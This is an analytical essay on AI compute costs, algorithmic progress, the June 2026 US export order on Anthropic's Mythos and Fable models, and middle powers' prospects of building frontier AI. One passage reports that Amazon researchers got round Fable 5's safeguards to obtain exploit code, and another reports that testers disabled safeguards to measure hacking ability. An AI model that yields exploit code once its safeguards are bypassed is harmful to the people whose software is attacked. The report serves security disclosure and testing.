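In December 2026 the spread view gained support from inside a leading company. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and many models used considerably less. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of benchmarks.

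If each H100 rented for $2.50 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $175 million, which many organisations could afford. backslashN took the news as a sign that it may already be difficult to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters.

There are two reasons to be careful. First, Kaplan said "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, as a reply to backslashN's post pointed out. Second, the final run is a tiny part of Anthropic's spending. At the assumed rental price, 10^26 operations would cost less than half a percent of what the company spends on compute in a year at its current rate. The rest includes the experiments that produce the methods for training models cheaply. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

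Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on the same day that the company also believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and that even publishing these compute figures hurt the company competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A rival with $175 million and ordinary methods would get a worse model. Kaplan's statement is good evidence that a shortage of chips for the final run won't keep the number of developers small. The number will depend more on how quickly the methods leak or others discover them independently.

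### Whether small developers get the same gains

The calculation of falling costs assumes that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this. It compared how much compute small language models needed to reach the same loss when trained with old and new methods. The main comparison was between the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory, and the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the newer design helped larger runs more.

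Most of the other improvements they tested, such as better activation functions and normalisation, gave small gains that did not grow with scale. When they extended their results to the compute budgets of 2023, the total improvement was about 3,360-fold. The move to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data accounted for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, they estimated that all the improvements together gave less than a 100-fold gain. They concluded that better algorithms had helped developers with large budgets more than those with small budgets.

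In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates from the results that efficiency improved by a factor of about 21,400 from 2017 to 2025 for developers who kept scaling up, but by a factor of only 155 for anyone who stayed at 10^18 operations. The larger gain means efficiency doubled every 7 months, and the smaller one means it doubled every 13 months. A capability that initially costs $1 billion would cost about $24 million three years later at the faster rate, and about $150 million at the slower rate.

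This probably exaggerates the handicap for a serious follower. At the rental price used above, $5 million buys a run of about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly three million times the 10^18 in Forethought's comparison. A developer working at that scale already gets most of the benefit of the Transformer. The experiments also stopped at about 10^18 operations, and Epoch AI points out that applying them to frontier models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data or reinforcement learning, which account for much of the recent progress. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain much of the overall gain, and notes that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute. A follower can buy good data or generate it with existing models.

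Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the effect is small when a company compares its methods over short periods. In an invented example, a company triples its training scale, and its new methods look 3.3 times as efficient as last year's at the new scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the old one. However, Davidson was considering a single company improving its own models. A follower training at a hundredth of the leader's scale could lose much more of the gain, although nobody has measured how much.

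There is even less evidence on reinforcement learning. A model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving earlier than large ones. Forethought suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning grow with scale but calls the question deeply uncertain. Some other gains shrink with scale. For example, one study that Forethought cites found that filtering training data helps small runs but eventually hurts large ones.

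Scale may also matter for finding new methods, which would affect whether an outsider could reach AGI first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the article's LessWrong copy replied that the three largest advances in the review all began at tiny scale. Both can be true if small groups invent methods and only large ones can show that they are worth using. In that case, an outsider might well have the missing idea, but a company with far more compute would probably be the first to turn it into AGI.

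### Campos's forecasts after four years

Nobody has built AGI, so the evidence so far can show trends but cannot confirm or refute forecasts about what the world will be like when AGI arrives.

| Forecast | Condition | Record to December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An organisation already trying in 2022 builds AGI (85%) | AGI before 2030 | Open. The three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were all at work in 2022 |
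| Compute is still centralised (60%) | AGI before 2030 | Open. Five companies owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025 |
| More companies are in the race (90%) | AGI after 2030 | Open. Many more companies train general models, but three make the whole top ten |
| Some governments are in the race (80%) | AGI after 2030 | Open. Governments fund and restrict developers, but none has built a frontier model itself |
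| China is more likely to lead than before 2030 (85%) | AGI after 2030 | Open. The best Chinese model is twelfth, and the American share of new compute is growing |
| There are more compute suppliers (90%) | AGI after 2030 | Open. Nvidia still dominates, and nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan |
| More than 50 companies in the race is plausible | None, but the date is 2030 | Open. The answer depends on who counts as being in the race |

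The forecasts that assume an early AGI fit the record rather well so far, as they should if AGI arrives soon. Those that assume a late one have had little time to come true. The number of companies may already be near 50, counting everyone who trains a general model, since China alone has dozens of developers. Far fewer companies have a realistic chance of leading.

Campos mainly expected governments to realise how powerful AGI would be and try to build it, perhaps through their defence ministries. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead required Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. A government that controls who may use a domestic company's models has less need to build its own.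 Campos also told a sceptical commenter that some governments would probably just fund the leading organisations or give them central roles in a national project, which would involve those governments in AGI development without adding a developer.

### Newcomers since 2023

Campos thought it unlikely that a new organisation could match the leaders' expertise within a couple of years, but xAI nearly caught up in roughly two. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, a few months after Campos wrote this, and it released Grok 4 in July 2025. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, Grok 4 scored 2.51, level with OpenAI's o3, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, scored 2.65. The frontier was rising by about 0.55 a year, so the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 equalled about three months of progress.

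This counts against the claim, though xAI started with researchers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI on its founding team and had the money to build some of the world's largest data centres. Campos had allowed for companies founded by veterans of leading laboratories, such as Adept and Cohere, but expected most of them to lack the compute and money of OpenAI and DeepMind.

xAI also seems to have made up for weaker methods with more chips. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated from models released between 2023 and 2025 that the compute needed to match a given capability fell by 16 to 60 times a year. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that a few inefficient models, including Grok 3, drove the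 result. Their developers had widely been thought to use enormous amounts of compute to compensate for poor efficiency, which made the next models at the same level look unusually cheap. If so, xAI's success shows that a very rich newcomer can buy its way close to the frontier, which is much less encouraging for a newcomer with ordinary funds.

xAI has not kept its position. Woodward and Rogoyski still include Grok among the frontier systems, now under the name SpaceXAI, but it has no model in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The company reached a level that had recently been the frontier and then failed to keep pace as the frontier moved.

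Other companies founded in 2023 have come fairly close with less compute. DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the British and American government testing institutes compared its hacking abilities with those of leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so those results reflect what the models can do rather than what customers could get from them.

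Newcomers can therefore get close to the frontier in two or three years, faster than Campos thought likely, but none founded since 2023 led in December 2026. The cost arithmetic predicts this pattern for companies that can afford to match an earlier frontier but cannot outspend the leaders. It suggests that if AGI is a fixed level of capability, other developers could reach it quite soon after the first.

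### Who gains from a longer wait

Extra time helps some possible developers more than others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If this happens by the end of 2027, Forethought thinks one of the current American leaders will very likely be first to build transformative AI. If it happens by 2035, the United States is still more likely to be first, but China has a substantial chance, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. The American leader might by then be a different company or a government project. If it happens by 2045, Forethought thinks the two countries are about equally likely to lead.

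Forethought expects China to gain partly because the main driver of AI progress may change over time. If AI transforms the world soon, most of the progress will probably come from better software, which favours whoever has the best researchers and models. If it happens later, the ability to build chip factories and expand industrial production may matter more, and China may be better at this than the United States.

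The note treats this as a serious drawback of delay, because authoritarian governments would have more influence over what happens afterwards. It roughly estimates that a future in which people keep control of AI is 55 to 90 percent more valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2045, mainly for this reason. The estimated value is also 30 to 50 percent higher in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, where a single company or government is more likely to gain extreme power. These estimates depend on judgements about political systems as well as about AI, and a reader who doubts that China will remain authoritarian, or that the United States will remain democratic, would reach different estimates.

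Forethought's scenarios also support the idea of many developers less than Campos's do. By 2045, two countries have an equal chance of leading instead of one being the clear favourite. A third country would need its own reason to gain ground on both, since the United States and China would also have two more decades to invest.

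## Middle powers that train their own models

Middle powers most often train their own models because they fear losing access to American ones. This danger was mostly theoretical until June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models for less than three weeks.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In April, Anthropic began sharing an early version of its Mythos model with a small group of companies and agencies, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The company calls this Project Glasswing. In early June, after weeks of negotiations, it offered the European Union access too, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards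 against misuse.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

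Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept little from foreign attackers that they could not get from other models.

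The Commerce Department acted under existing law by sending an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes this as new in two ways. The department had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had said that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

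On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, all of them American, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign staff of those partners and of Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government which foreign partners could use Mythos 5. Meanwhile OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

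Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Gabriel Attal, who is running to succeed him, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) pointed out at the time that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still on sale and open-weight models were only months behind, so the economic damage was probably small.

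A government that only wants protection against another cut-off can download an open-weight model, store the weights and keep enough chips to run it. This is cheaper than training a model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend it and estimate that the computing would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. But a country that wants to build AGI needs its own developer, because a stored model does not give it the means to do so.

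### France

Mistral is the strongest candidate to build AGI outside the United States and China. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company in Paris in April 2023. Mistral released a preview of its best model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and the model's weights on 29 October. Large 4 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion of them for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than if it used them all.

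Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts the training time at about two months. If each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s and ran at 40 percent of its top speed, the training compute was roughly

3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 60 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

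This is a fifth of the 10^26 that Schwab and colleagues use to define a frontier developer. At $2.50 per H100-hour, renting the same capacity would cost about $34 million. The cluster draws 10 megawatts, according to Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). OpenAI disclosed 190 times as much power at the end of 2025.

The Mistral Large 4 preview scored 38 points on Artificial Analysis's index, ranking 64th of 225 models. It was the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, but open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Later in October, Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index, in which 60 percent of the tests are private or have secret answers. The preview fell to 25 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed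 at 58 (Le Fil IA, 2026, *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points*). Twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points each. Their developers may have tuned them to the public tests, or the new tests may contain more of the tasks on which closed models are stronger.

These scores probably understate the final version's performance, because Mistral gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning. In that time its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28 to 41 percent. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 40 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Mistral also published blind comparisons of code, in which graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 on 64 percent of prompts but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78 percent.

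Some of Mistral's claims go too far. Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but it scored 51 percent on the cybersecurity index in Mistral's own announcement, behind two Chinese open models at 56 and 57 percent. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) calls Large 4 "mid-pack", which seems fair. That is still a good result for a training run that many companies could afford.

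Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, with Samsung among the investors. The final training run for Large 4 cost roughly 1 percent of the amount raised, so the company could pay for much larger runs. But €3 billion would cover Anthropic's compute bill for only about a month.

Mistral has one source of income that does not require the best model. Stock says that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare mainly ask for uninterrupted service, because they worry about losing access to closed models. This gives Mistral some protection from the loop in which the best models earn nearly all the revenue, although nobody knows how much these customers will pay.

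### Six other candidates

Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China in October, so the other six countries' models were presumably at least 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the old index. Stanford HAI's count of notable models by country for 2025 does not list Japan, India or the United Arab Emirates.

| Country | Developers and models | Trained from scratch? | Compute and money |
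| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | Mistral: Large 4 (2026) | Yes | 3,800 Nvidia chips for the run; €3 billion raised in 2026 |
| Canada | Cohere: Command A (2025) | Yes | Up to C$240 million from the federal government |
| South Korea | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and others | The state contest requires it | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips promised to government and industry |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute: Falcon; MBZUAI and G42: K2 Think (2025) | Falcon yes; K2 Think builds on Alibaba's Qwen | About $148 billion invested in AI at home and abroad since early 2024 |
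| Japan | Preferred Networks: PLaMo; several others | Some | State subsidies for developers' compute |
| India | Sarvam: a model with 105 billion parameters (2026) | Yes, but an earlier model built on one of Mistral's | A supercomputer with Emirati finance and American chips |
| United Kingdom | A consortium's national open-weight model, planned for late 2026 | Not clear | £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030 |

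Canada's candidate is Cohere, a Toronto company co-founded by a co-author of the 2017 Transformer paper. Cohere sells models that companies can run on their own hardware. Command A, for example, has 111 billion parameters and runs on two Nvidia chips. This is a sensible business, but it gives Cohere little reason to train a frontier model. The C$240 million that the government promised in December 2024 would pay for only about two days of Anthropic's compute at the late-2026 rate. Cohere has since merged with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, which gives it a base in Europe and more government customers.

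South Korea has the most organised national programme. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national models, with the goal of reaching 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry supplies the teams with chips and data and eliminates the weakest in stages. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, because its model processed images using weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The rule is strict, but it makes the teams learn to train a complete model. Negele and colleagues note that South Korea also leads the world in high-bandwidth memory, which every advanced AI chip uses. No other country on the list supplies a part that Nvidia needs in such quantities.

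The United Arab Emirates has the money to train its own models and may soon have the chips. It has agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt data-centre campus and could receive permission to import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. According to early reports of the deal, about a fifth of the chips would go to G42, an AI company with close ties to the state, and most of the rest to American companies. G42's yearly share alone could match the computing power of perhaps 250,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than two weeks. In return, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China, so it probably could not use these chips for a project that Washington opposed.

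Japan and the United Arab Emirates together account for more than two-thirds of disclosed government funding for national AI projects, according to an index from the Center for a New American Security that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Japan spreads its support across several developers and aims for a domestic fallback in selected areas. It has capital, chip-equipment makers and electronics companies, but no developer comparable to Mistral.

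India has chosen to put useful models into schools and clinics before competing at the frontier. Its best-known developer, Sarvam, trains models on Indian languages. Sarvam adapted one of Mistral's models in 2025 and trained its own in 2026, which shows that a team can learn to do this quickly. Sarvam's models are still much smaller than Large 4, and India depends on foreign capital and chips.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and employs many of the United Kingdom's best AI researchers, but it belongs to Alphabet, an American company. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order to Google could stop DeepMind's British staff from using models they helped build. The country's main public supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 H100-class chips and draws 5 megawatts. At the usual efficiency, it would take about 18 months to complete a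 training run of 10^26 operations. The government also plans a £750 million supercomputer for 2030, and in April 2026 its Sovereign AI Unit launched a £500 million fund for domestic companies. No official document sets a goal of matching the frontier.

All seven countries rely mainly on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, and made by a Taiwanese company. The US government can refuse export licences for new chips, as it has for China. Disabling chips already running in France or South Korea would be much harder, so in a crisis a country could rely more on its installed chips than on those it has ordered.

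### State-run and defence projects

Several governments have trained models through public institutions. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi state research centre, developed Falcon. In Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and code. They trained the larger, 70-billion-parameter version from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens. By the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 6 × 10^24 operations, a third of the estimate for Large 4. Saudi Arabia is developing Arabic-language models and plans to spend more than $100 billion, mostly on data centres, through its state company HUMAIN.

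Defence ministries appear to buy and adapt models rather than train large ones. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives its services access to Mistral's models. While Mistral was testing Large 4 in October, it gave state authorities and selected partners a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. The United States takes a similar approach. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs its national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers.

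There is no public evidence that any middle power has a secret project to train a frontier model. Such a project would be hard to hide, since a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts. A project on the scale of Large 4 would be much easier to hide, because its 10 megawatts would be an ordinary load for a commercial data centre.

### The case against national capability

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability, and that the gap is more likely to widen than close. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and a one-gigawatt data centre almost $40 billion. The owner must replace the chips within a few years to keep up. Research staff account for another quarter to half of a model's development cost, and money alone cannot buy the know-how the leading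 laboratories have accumulated.

National projects may not make a country independent. About 70 percent of the projects in the Center for a New American Security's index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds a national data centre to avoid American cloud companies still uses American chips in it.

This dependence does not mean the projects will fail. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch lithography machines. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone. The risk is that a supplier would use its position to stop a project, which is easier to imagine after the June episode.

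Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, make the case for Europe in particular. In late 2025 they estimated that Mistral's best model was 6 to 12 months behind the American and Chinese leaders. EU start-ups received about 6 percent of the world's AI start-up funding in the first half of 2024. Pension funds, which can wait many years for a return, hold assets worth 32 percent of GDP in the EU, compared with 142 percent in the United States. Mistral's revenue in 2024 was about $30 million, while OpenAI's had reached an annual rate of $10 billion by June 2025. Negele and colleagues suspect that a lag of a few months is enough to lose most of the market, and that using AI to automate AI research will lengthen the lag.

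Energy prices matter less than they suggest. EU industrial electricity cost 158 percent more than American electricity in 2023, but a 10-megawatt cluster running for two months uses about 14,400 megawatt-hours, which would cost around €2 million at €150 per megawatt-hour. That is a small part of what the chips cost. Delay is a more serious obstacle. Approval for new European data centres takes 48 months on average, so a country that began planning only after someone else had built AGI could wait four years for a data centre.

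Large public programmes have also been slow. The EU's InvestAI programme aimed to raise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but AI Frontiers reported in June 2026 that the EU had scaled down its gigafactory plans. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000 newer chips. AI Frontiers also reported that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still had weaker models than OpenAI and Anthropic.

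### What a national budget can buy later

The reply is based on the falling cost of reaching any fixed level of capability. Woodward and Rogoyski accept the trend and write that "a determined state can always build last year's model". They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level halves every eight months, which is slower than most of the estimates above. Even at that rate, a training run that costs a frontier developer $3 billion would cost about $130 million three years later, well within the budget of any of the seven governments.

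The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as success. Woodward and Rogoyski write about cyber defence, where last year's model may be useless against an attacker using this year's. Their argument is strong for that purpose, but it does not rule out France or South Korea building AGI, and Large 4 is some evidence that they could. The cluster that trained it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about ten months, and Kaplan says most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that.

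But besides compute for the final run, a follower needs good methods and a team that has trained large models before. Mistral's model is well behind Anthropic's partly because Anthropic has better methods, which a national budget does not automatically buy. The need for an experienced team is the best argument for supporting national developers while their models are mediocre. A government that supports a team training a new model every year will have that team ready when the cost falls, rather than having to assemble one from scratch.

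The other uncertainty is how the US government would react. In June 2026 it restricted a model three days after release, over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. It would have far more reason to restrict chips and models after an American company built AGI. A country with 30,000 or more good chips already installed could keep training models despite the restrictions, but one that relied on rented American capacity could not.

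### Late entry and late arrival

France is the most plausible late entrant among the seven. Mistral already trains large models from scratch on its own hardware, and it could probably build AGI some years after the first developer if the necessary methods became known. Mistral lacks compute for experiments and the revenue to pay for that compute. South Korea comes next, with several teams, rich industrial companies and a large supply of chips on the way, but its developers have yet to match the best open-weight models. The Emirates could enter if the United States let them use enough of the chips on Emirati territory and if they could recruit the researchers they lack.

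Canada and the United Kingdom are less likely to become late entrants. In Canada, Cohere would have to change its strategy and obtain many times its current compute. Britain has the researchers, but it would need a domestic company able to hire them away from DeepMind and other American employers. Japan could fund an attempt but has no obvious developer to lead it, and India is short of chips and capital. Any of these countries could improve its chances by pooling money and chips with other middle powers.

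If the first AGI is still many years away, today's developers matter less and industrial strengths matter more. Japan and South Korea would look stronger, because both make important parts of the chip supply chain and have companies that could expand into AI hardware. India would have time to turn its large supply of engineers into a research workforce, and Britain could grow new companies from the people DeepMind has trained. France and Canada could lose their head start if a larger foreign company bought Mistral or Cohere.

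On present trends, none of the seven is likely to build AGI first, even in 2045. South Korea and Japan have the best chance if hardware becomes the main constraint. If AGI requires a new idea, the United Kingdom, France and Canada have stronger research traditions, though a rival with more compute could overtake them.

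## The proposal for a joint frontier project among middle powers

No single middle power can match the spending of a leading American AI company, but a group of them might. Days after the June 2026 cut-off, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that a joint frontier developer would cost about $500 billion over four years. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, describes himself as a sceptic of the idea. He wrote that readers could take the essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that no such plan would work.

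*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), an earlier and more hopeful proposal from Oxford, argues that "bridge powers" outside the United States and China could probably train frontier models within a few years by pooling the computing they own, plan or could readily obtain. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a summary of the same work, values the EU's existing and planned AI computing centres at more than €20 billion, roughly a twentieth of Leicht's figure.

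The two figures differ so much because training one large model costs much less than staying at the frontier. Five EU "gigafactories" with 100,000 H100-class chips each could together complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six days. The Blueprint acknowledges that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take much more investment, which Leicht tried to estimate.

### What $500 billion would buy

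| Item | Cost over four years |
| --- | --- |
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures against a political backlash | $80 billion |
| Pay, including compensation for shares that recruits give up | $65 billion |
| Buying existing companies and teams | $25 billion |
| Temporary computing until the data centres open | $25 billion |
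| Energy, power generation and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that the figures might be off by a lot but thinks they have the right order of magnitude. The largest item, the data centres, looks reasonable. They would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would cost $200 billion to $240 billion at the price Woodward and Rogoyski give. Leicht adds a premium because the coalition would be inexperienced and buying in a crowded market.

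It is less clear that 3 million chips would be enough. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, they would provide more than four times the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But at its recent rate of growth, OpenAI would pass the project's four-year total in early 2027. Leicht replies that the project would have few customers at first and could use most of its chips for research. That would help it catch up, but the project would need revenue or another large grant to stay level afterwards.

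The $65 billion for pay would cover seven founders, about 150 senior researchers and a technical staff of 3,000. The technical staff account for $40 billion, or more than $3 million a year each, because the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. Most recruits would come from frontier laboratories and bring those laboratories' methods with them, which Leicht calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". He expects methods to become harder to acquire this way as laboratories divide their work into closed teams and AI agents do more of the work.

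The Blueprint finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. This number includes people who moved to American companies years ago, so it is weak evidence of how many would return. Leicht proposes buying Mistral, Cohere and other European and Canadian companies for their staff and data, but not building the project around them, because he thinks top researchers see them as failed competitors.

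Leicht expects the project to produce its first model within months of the first data centres opening, and expects that model to be a few months behind the frontier. If all went well, the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. This schedule would need emergency planning rules to avoid Europe's usual delays in approving data centres. As a precedent, Leicht cites Germany's construction of liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

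In a June interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Leicht said that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the project's cost, because chips would become scarcer and American laboratories would pull further ahead. By that estimate, a project launched in December 2026 would cost about $600 billion.

### Who would take part

Leicht's ideal coalition is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. Europe would bring most of the money, Britain and Canada researchers, Japan and South Korea their positions in the chip supply chain, and Australia and Canada sites for data centres. Because Britain, South Korea and Japan each still hope for a good bilateral deal with Washington, he doubts they would join at first, which would leave the EU, Canada and Australia.

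The United States could break up even this group by offering one member data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht therefore proposes that members commit most of their money at the start, with no way to withdraw it. The money would go to a company organised like a frontier laboratory. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company, so that ministries could not interfere in its technical work. The governments would own the company's shares and could sell some later, an arrangement he compares to Airbus.

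American pressure is a harder problem than the project's design. The project would need Nvidia's chips, and it would need American coding agents until it had built its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models. The US government could also impose tariffs or reduce military and intelligence cooperation.

Leicht would protect the project with a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped chip sales to the project, the coalition would hold back the Dutch lithography machines and other inputs that Nvidia's suppliers need. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. But this threat would work slowly, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already have. A ban on chip sales would stop the project's construction at once. Leicht calls the shield a highly risky bet, partly because it uses up leverage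 that could have secured access to American models instead. He also thinks Washington might assume the project would fail like earlier European efforts, and ignore it until it was too late to stop.

### The four scenarios

Whether the project is worth $500 billion depends on what governments would get without it. The Carnegie Endowment paper *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) reduces this to two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium, which together give four scenarios.

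Chokepoint World, one of the four scenarios, combines fast progress with a large premium. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because it has learned to block distillation, and the United States restricts access to the best of them.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Case for a joint project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Greatest need, poor chance of catching up |
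| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Considerable need, best chance of catching up |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Weak, because cheap models are nearly as good and countries must adapt quickly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Weakest, because countries gain most by using cheap models well |

Leicht argues for a joint project in Chokepoint World, where a country without its own frontier model is at the mercy of those who have one. The project would also be most likely to fail there. Suppose it takes two years to build what a leading company has today. The project will finish with a sixteenth of the leader's compute if that compute quadruples every year, and with almost two-thirds if it grows by a quarter each year. A joint project therefore makes most sense when the premium is large and progress has slowed. AGI would also arrive later if progress were slow, so a coalition has a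 better chance of building it in the 2040s than of beating American companies to it this decade.

Governments can't know which scenario they will face. The two variables are also linked, because progress driven by large amounts of compute tends to widen the leader's advantage.

### Staying a few months behind

A less ambitious public project could stay slightly behind the frontier and release its model's weights. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, said supporters argue that the best open model in the world would no longer be Chinese, and that the Americans could welcome this because the project would not aim to take their business.

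Leicht thinks they would object for two reasons. If the follower stayed four months behind, every terrorist group and hostile state would obtain each dangerous capability four months after an American company developed it. American companies would also have only four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

The supporters' answer to the security objection holds up well as long as the public model is no more capable than the Chinese ones, since attackers can already download those. The answer fails if the project gets closer to the frontier than the Chinese developers, as its funders presumably want. The commercial objection is harder to answer, because a free model good enough to replace Chinese ones would also attract some customers of American companies. Keeping the weights private would address much of both objections, but the project would then no longer provide an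 alternative to Chinese open models.

Leicht also doubts that a follower would be much use. If the United States restricts access to its best models, a follower cannot distil them or even observe what they do, and being second gives no protection. If access stays open, importing American models is cheaper. In a reply, *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praised the essay but warned that its all-or-nothing framing could become an argument for doing nothing.

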